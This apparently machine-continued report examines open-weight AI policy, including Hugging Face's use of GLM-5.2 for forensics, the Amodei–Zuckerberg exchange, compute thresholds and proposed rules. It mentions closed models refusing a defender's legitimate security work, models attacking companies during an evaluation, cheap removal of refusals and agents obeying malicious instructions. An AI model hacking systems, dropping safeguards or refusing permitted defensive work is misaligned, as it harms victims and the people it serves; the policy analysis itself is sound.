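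Hugging Face's team first sent records of the intrusion to leading closed models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. GLM-5.2 helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

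GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was good enough to read the logs, which is easier than carrying out the attack. Hugging Face also didn't need permission to investigate from any frontier developer, including the one whose models had attacked it. This is a modest example of published weights limiting a powerful company's control.

The case doesn't show that open weights stopped the attack. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 for forensic analysis, whereas Zuckerberg cites the incident as an example of open models helping to "patch vulnerabilities". OpenAI's own security team had also noticed the activity.

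Hugging Face is an unusual victim too, with its own GPUs and many AI engineers. Cost needn't exclude smaller organisations, since eight rented H200 GPUs could hold GLM-5.2 for about $24 an hour at the rate used earlier. Forkast notes that the model has an MIT licence, so a victim wouldn't have to negotiate with Z.ai. Finding someone who can set it up during an attack may be harder.

### What trusted access could have done

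A closed provider could have avoided the refusals by vetting Hugging Face's security team in advance and loosening the safeguards on the team's accounts. Anthropic had already done something similar when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. This kind of trusted access would have given Hugging Face a stronger model than GLM-5.2. The provider could have watched for misuse, and criminals wouldn't have received the same tool.

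Hugging Face itself says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Defenders would also need to arrange trusted access in advance, because a company under attack at the weekend can't wait for a provider to approve its application.

Trusted access has two drawbacks that are harder to fix. The first is that the customer has to share confidential data with the provider. The attack records mentioned working credentials, and with GLM-5.2 none of them left Hugging Face's systems. A provider could promise to protect this data, but the AI Frontiers article calls such promises "parchment guarantees" because the customer has no technical means of enforcing them.

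Trusted access also lets the provider decide whom to trust. A large American company would probably qualify sooner than a small foreign one, and a victim investigating the provider's own model would be in the awkward position of needing that provider's approval. Trusted access could have solved most of Hugging Face's security problem, but it leaves the same few companies deciding who can defend themselves.

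### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a post published by the company. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. The government could do this whether or not it publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

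His second fear is that models will be used in cyber or biological attacks, or will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But forbidding American businesses to use the models wouldn't reduce this risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

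Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses. He rejects its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". He expects attackers to have an especially large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

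Amodei's main fear is also of concentrated power. He worries about a foreign state holding the strongest AI, while Zuckerberg worries about any small group holding it, including American companies. Chip controls address the danger from abroad but also help American companies keep the largest clusters. Someone who fears a coup by an American president or executive, as Davidson and colleagues do, would also want checks at home.

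### The answers to Amodei

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open-weight models the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier company, either while it tests a new model or because someone with early access makes a mistake.

Events in 2026 support his prediction about where accidents start. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A Meta model hacked another company only days before Zuckerberg published his essay, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). But the first harm to occur isn't necessarily the worst. Releasing weights also doesn't make a company's own tests safer, so Amodei could accept the prediction and still want tests before a release.

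Other critics object to the tests. According to Kahn (2026), the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI". Many Americans associate the DMV, the office that licenses drivers, with long queues. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Zuckerberg fears that slowing American releases by even a month could make the country lose its lead. He proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models instead, so that it can repair important systems early.

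On biology, Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wants governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments, and to adjust if harmful examples appear. Adjusting after the fact would be reasonable for a service that a company can change overnight, but it is much less reassuring for published weights, because the first harmful example could be an epidemic and people would already have the model.

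The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a position closer to Amodei's. It thinks regulation should focus on a model's capabilities and risks, not on openness alone, and that institutions should adapt to powerful AI being widely available. It also points out that professionals need open models for sensitive data and authorised security testing, as Hugging Face did.

### Disagreements about facts

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The July letter's signatories and Zuckerberg both rely on a comparison with open-source software, in which many people can find and fix flaws. The comparison works for flaws in software that a model examines, but less well for flaws in the model itself. Users of an open-source program normally want its updates, but a criminal has no reason to install an update that makes a model refuse to help him.

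The answer probably differs between fields, since defenders can usually fix software much faster than they can produce a vaccine. Zuckerberg could therefore be right that wide access will make computers safer, and Amodei could also be right to warn about biological viruses.

The evidence for the claim about safeguards is similarly mixed. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure what Llama 3 would do without its refusals because Meta had published the weights, but they also found that the refusals gave little protection. Amodei accepts that new training methods may make open-weight models safer, and wants tests to settle the question. The Trump administration told developers in August that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in a news agency report carried by Business Standard.

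Amodei and Zuckerberg give similar estimates of the lag. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of the American frontier, and Zuckerberg thinks companies copy innovations within months. Both estimates fit the measured lag of four to eight months reasonably well. The two men disagree about how to respond, although both support the chip controls. Amodei wants to restrict large-scale distillation, which he thinks lets China partly evade those controls, while Zuckerberg defends the right to learn from anything one can observe.

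A long lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it also leaves the public with an older model if a leading company abuses a new one. If progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger gap in capability. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks models can complete, a model six months ahead can complete tasks 2.4 times as long. If self-improving AI cut the doubling time to one month, a model with the same lead could complete tasks 64 times as long.

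### Which danger matters more

People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether to publish a model. Suppose a release would lower the chance that a small group seizes lasting power by 0.1 percentage points and raise the chance of an attack that kills millions by 0.2 percentage points. Someone should then favour the release only if they think the seizure of power would be more than twice as bad as the attack. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

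Both sides can also argue that waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late. A government with loyal AI soldiers and officials might never lose power, and nobody can recall published weights once people start misusing them.

A developer may be able to share power without publishing weights. Giving courts, legislators and rival companies access to its newest closed model would probably do more to prevent a monopoly than publishing that model's weights six months later, and it would help criminals less. But somebody would have to make the developer keep providing that access, which isn't necessary once the weights are public.

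## Rules on training, on release and on use

A law can regulate a model when its developer trains it, when the developer publishes the weights, when a company hosts it for others, or when someone uses it. Publication is the last point at which regulating the developer can affect everyone who later holds the weights. Most binding rules so far depend on how much compute was used in training, and many open-weight models fall below the compute thresholds.

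### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

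The Act exempts developers of open-source models from producing the technical documentation it requires from others, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk level. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. The $20 million clauses in the licences of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open therefore probably disqualify both models, while DeepSeek's MIT-style terms should qualify.

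Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off its service in Europe, but can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Publishing weights counts as a release, but the state can't forbid it.

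The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in similar form from sources other than AI models. A developer therefore can't discount dangerous information just because another company's open-weight model already provides it. This partly avoids the problem of many small increases in risk adding up, because the comparison is with a world without such models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiations that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

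### Which open-weight models cross the thresholds

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and the two illustrative calculations for K3.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
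| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Kimi K3 | 0.9–2.6 × 10²⁵ | uncertain | probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |

The only clear "yes" in the table is for a dense model from 2024, which is weaker than the others. The others are mixture-of-experts models, which need less compute. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens but would need 160 trillion to reach 10²⁶, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need about 40 trillion tokens to cross the EU threshold and 400 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

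Even if training K3 took more than 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot AI would be exempt from most of California's duties because its annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June 2026. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it doesn't track how dangerous their models are.

AI Frontiers objects to compute thresholds for a different reason. It calls them a "regulatory cliff" because a developer that crosses one may suddenly face uncertain liability for what other people do with its model. Closed developers can comply more easily, since they can still control how people use their models. This criticism is fair for laws that make developers liable for misuse by others, but it applies less to California's law, which mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents.

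### When someone else changes the model

The Commission's guidelines also cover people who modify a published model. As a rough test, a person becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Cursor clearly passes this test with Composer 2, for which it appears to have used about three times as much compute as Moonshot AI used for K2.5. The added training alone exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If Cursor offers the model in Europe, it should have the duties that come with systemic risk, even though the model it started from was below the threshold.

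Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the limit. A third of K2.5's training compute would cost about $3.3 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, while the tester who removed most of its refusals spent less than $500. A limit low enough to include that work would also include a great many harmless projects. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. A compute limit is a reasonable way to find the few companies that add a lot of capability to a published model, but not the people who remove its safeguards.

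### China's draft export controls

China may be the first country to control the publication of weights directly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and design of a model that meets any of these conditions:

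- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Reports disagree about the rule's scope. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of the relevant size, but says the rule would apply only if the developer had also used "important data", which is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, agrees with Akin that each condition is enough by itself. It treats important data as a separate test with its own exceptions, including one that applies when such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets certain other conditions. The law firms' reading is probably the safer guide, because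 they go through the draft's criteria one by one.

On that reading, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both qualify by size, though judging by the earlier estimates for K3, neither is likely to have used 10²⁶ FLOP. The ranking test could also cover a small, efficient model that no compute threshold would. A model would stop meeting that test as better models appeared, so its developer could avoid the licence by waiting, unless the model also met one of the fixed conditions.

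The draft would restrict open releases much less than these thresholds suggest. In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A company publishing a restricted model for the first time would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. According to Akin, the automatic licence is only for restricted technologies, so a developer couldn't use it to publish anything covered by the proposed ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

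Most open-weight releases could therefore continue, but the developer would have to tell the government first, while it can still stop the release. Officials could later make the licence less automatic without setting up a new system. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks it's unclear what the promise of immediate clearance means in practice. Colville also expects that compliance could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with foreign cloud providers.

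The Commerce Ministry would not restrict online services, because a foreign customer who uses a model through an app or website never receives its weights. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. This could encourage a company to publish a model for everyone, because that might be easier than installing it privately for one foreign bank.

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, which is different from getting a licence. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

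The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in state media, defended the proposal and repeated that most AI technology would remain free to export. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, but it also treats the consultation as open, so it is only weak evidence of where the draft stands. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, China's main economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

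### American decisions about release

The United States has moved in the other direction. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models, mainly for hacking ability. On 4 August officials told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The exclusion also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. At a conference around the same time, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, praised American open-source AI and said formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it took effect.

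Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still repair it after release. For Chinese models, though, the decision may change little. Chinese developers did not have to submit their models to the voluntary American programme, and American officials can download and test the models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The decision matters more for Meta and Nvidia, because officials lose the chance to examine their models while the companies can still change them.

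Congress has considered both encouraging open weights and giving the government more control over releases. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced on 1 September. According to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a Global Times editorial hostile to the bill, it would promote the use of American open models and require regular public warnings about risks from models made by "foreign adversaries". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill's aims similarly. The warnings might influence a hospital's choice of model, but they wouldn't stop anyone from downloading one.

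Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in mid-September on a stronger draft bill, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The government could use that power to stop Meta from publishing dangerous weights, but not to stop Moonshot AI from publishing them in China.

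The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend for three years state rules on how companies build AI, which would put much of California's and New York's laws at risk. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to admit independent auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). Auditors could check whether a company had tested a model properly before publishing it, but not how people used it afterwards.

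The government has more options with closed models than with open-weight ones. In June 2026, for example, the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, as Shivam notes.

### What hosts and repositories could do

Companies that host published models can still see their customers' prompts, so a law could require them to block certain requests, keep records and report suspected attacks. This would restore a lot of control over people who use hosts because they can't afford the hardware. Determined attackers could move to a host in a country without the rule, or rent a bare server and run the model themselves.

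Companies that rent out servers know less. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. Identity checks would make it riskier to rent GPUs for a crime. But $500 of fine-tuning or $1,000 spent building a Firefox exploit looks like any other small job, so a reporting rule based on the amount of compute would miss both. The rule would be more useful against someone running a thousand agents.

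Rules could require model repositories such as Hugging Face to remove models that have been stripped of their safeguards. Many people who download these models probably couldn't strip the safeguards themselves, so removal would help against casual misuse, including fake sexual images. It would do little against groups that share files privately. Automated checks already exist for hidden malicious code. Özcan and colleagues describe one such tool, Guardian, which has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on these platforms. It protects people who download models, but doesn't measure how much harm they could do with them.

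Some American proposals would go further and make it a crime to upload or even download certain open models, according to AI Frontiers. A ban could deter companies and universities, which have reputations to protect. Enforcing it against individuals would require monitoring what they store on their own computers and would punish researchers along with criminals.

### Rules on use and on dangerous materials

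Hacking, fraud and building biological weapons are already crimes whichever model someone uses. Prosecutors can apply these laws to a person running K3 at home, but usually only after investigators have discovered the crime and found the person. A developer's licence adds little further restraint. Özcan and colleagues point to reports of military use of Meta's models despite a licence clause forbidding it.

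For biology, a rule on materials, such as the DNA screening that Pilz and colleagues suggest, may work better than a rule on models. Özcan and colleagues also recommend closer oversight of laboratory equipment and sensitive biological databases. AI Frontiers, which opposes most limits on open models, says suppliers of dangerous materials should be among those who help reduce risk.

Present rules on buying synthetic DNA have gaps. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy it only from suppliers that screen their orders, but didn't cover people spending their own money. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. Suppliers also screen against known dangerous sequences, so a new one might get through. Hackers don't need materials that a supplier could screen, so the nearest equivalent safeguard against them is fixing the software they might attack.

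### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose that developers open a model only as far as tests show is safe. AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set risk levels and testing methods. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded the risk limits but was valuable for science, the developer would let only approved researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they never receive the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

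Approved downloads have a practical weakness, because they fail if a single recipient leaks the file. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have a copy and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Sandboxes keep the weights with the developer, which avoids leaks like that of Meta's first Llama. But users lose some of the advantages of having the weights themselves, such as being able to keep confidential data on their own machines. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to pay to build and monitor sandboxes.

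AI Frontiers published its case against restricting frontier models soon after the proposal appeared, though not as a reply to it. It argues that general-purpose technology should be open by default and that governments should restrict it only when evidence makes them confident that the risk is unacceptable. But AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside tests before release if necessary. The results would go to institutes like CAISI, and the developer would have to explain its decision.

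Both positions allow testing, and they differ mainly over what to do when the results are unclear. Waiting seems more reasonable when a model is much more capable than anything already published, because a mistaken release could not be undone. If people can already download several similar models, withholding one more achieves little. In either case, a developer outside the system could still publish an equivalent model.

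### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get a "safe harbour", or legal protection, for cooperating against security threats and the distillation of their models. Developers want to cooperate on these problems, but competition law can make it risky for rivals to coordinate.

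The aim is to give users a dependable alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies tend to publish weights as one-offs, so a business building on them can't plan for the next version. The Manhattan Institute also cites a 2025 test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on two closed American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such attacks at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights weren't the cause.

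More secure American models would help hospitals and other legitimate users, but someone planning an attack could still remove the models' refusals or choose a Chinese model. An American model about as capable as K3 would add little to what attackers already have, and it might still win customers if it was cheap and more trustworthy. One that clearly surpassed K3 would give attackers capabilities they lack now, and Chinese developers might then respond with stronger releases of their own.

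The schedule could also conflict with the risk evaluation. A company might publish a model whose safety is in doubt to keep its safe harbour, or an evaluator might hesitate to fail a model that customers were expecting. The law would have to let companies miss a release for safety reasons without losing the safe harbour, but also stop them from using safety as an excuse to publish nothing.

Developers may not like the terms. They want protection from distillation, but publishing a model's weights lets anyone distil it more easily than through a paid service. The Manhattan Institute recognises that the releases must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It calls the range of suitable models narrow. A developer could publish an older model that it no longer needs to sell, as Meta appears to have done with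 Muse Spark Open. If even that would lose it more in sales than cooperation was worth, it could decline the safe harbour.
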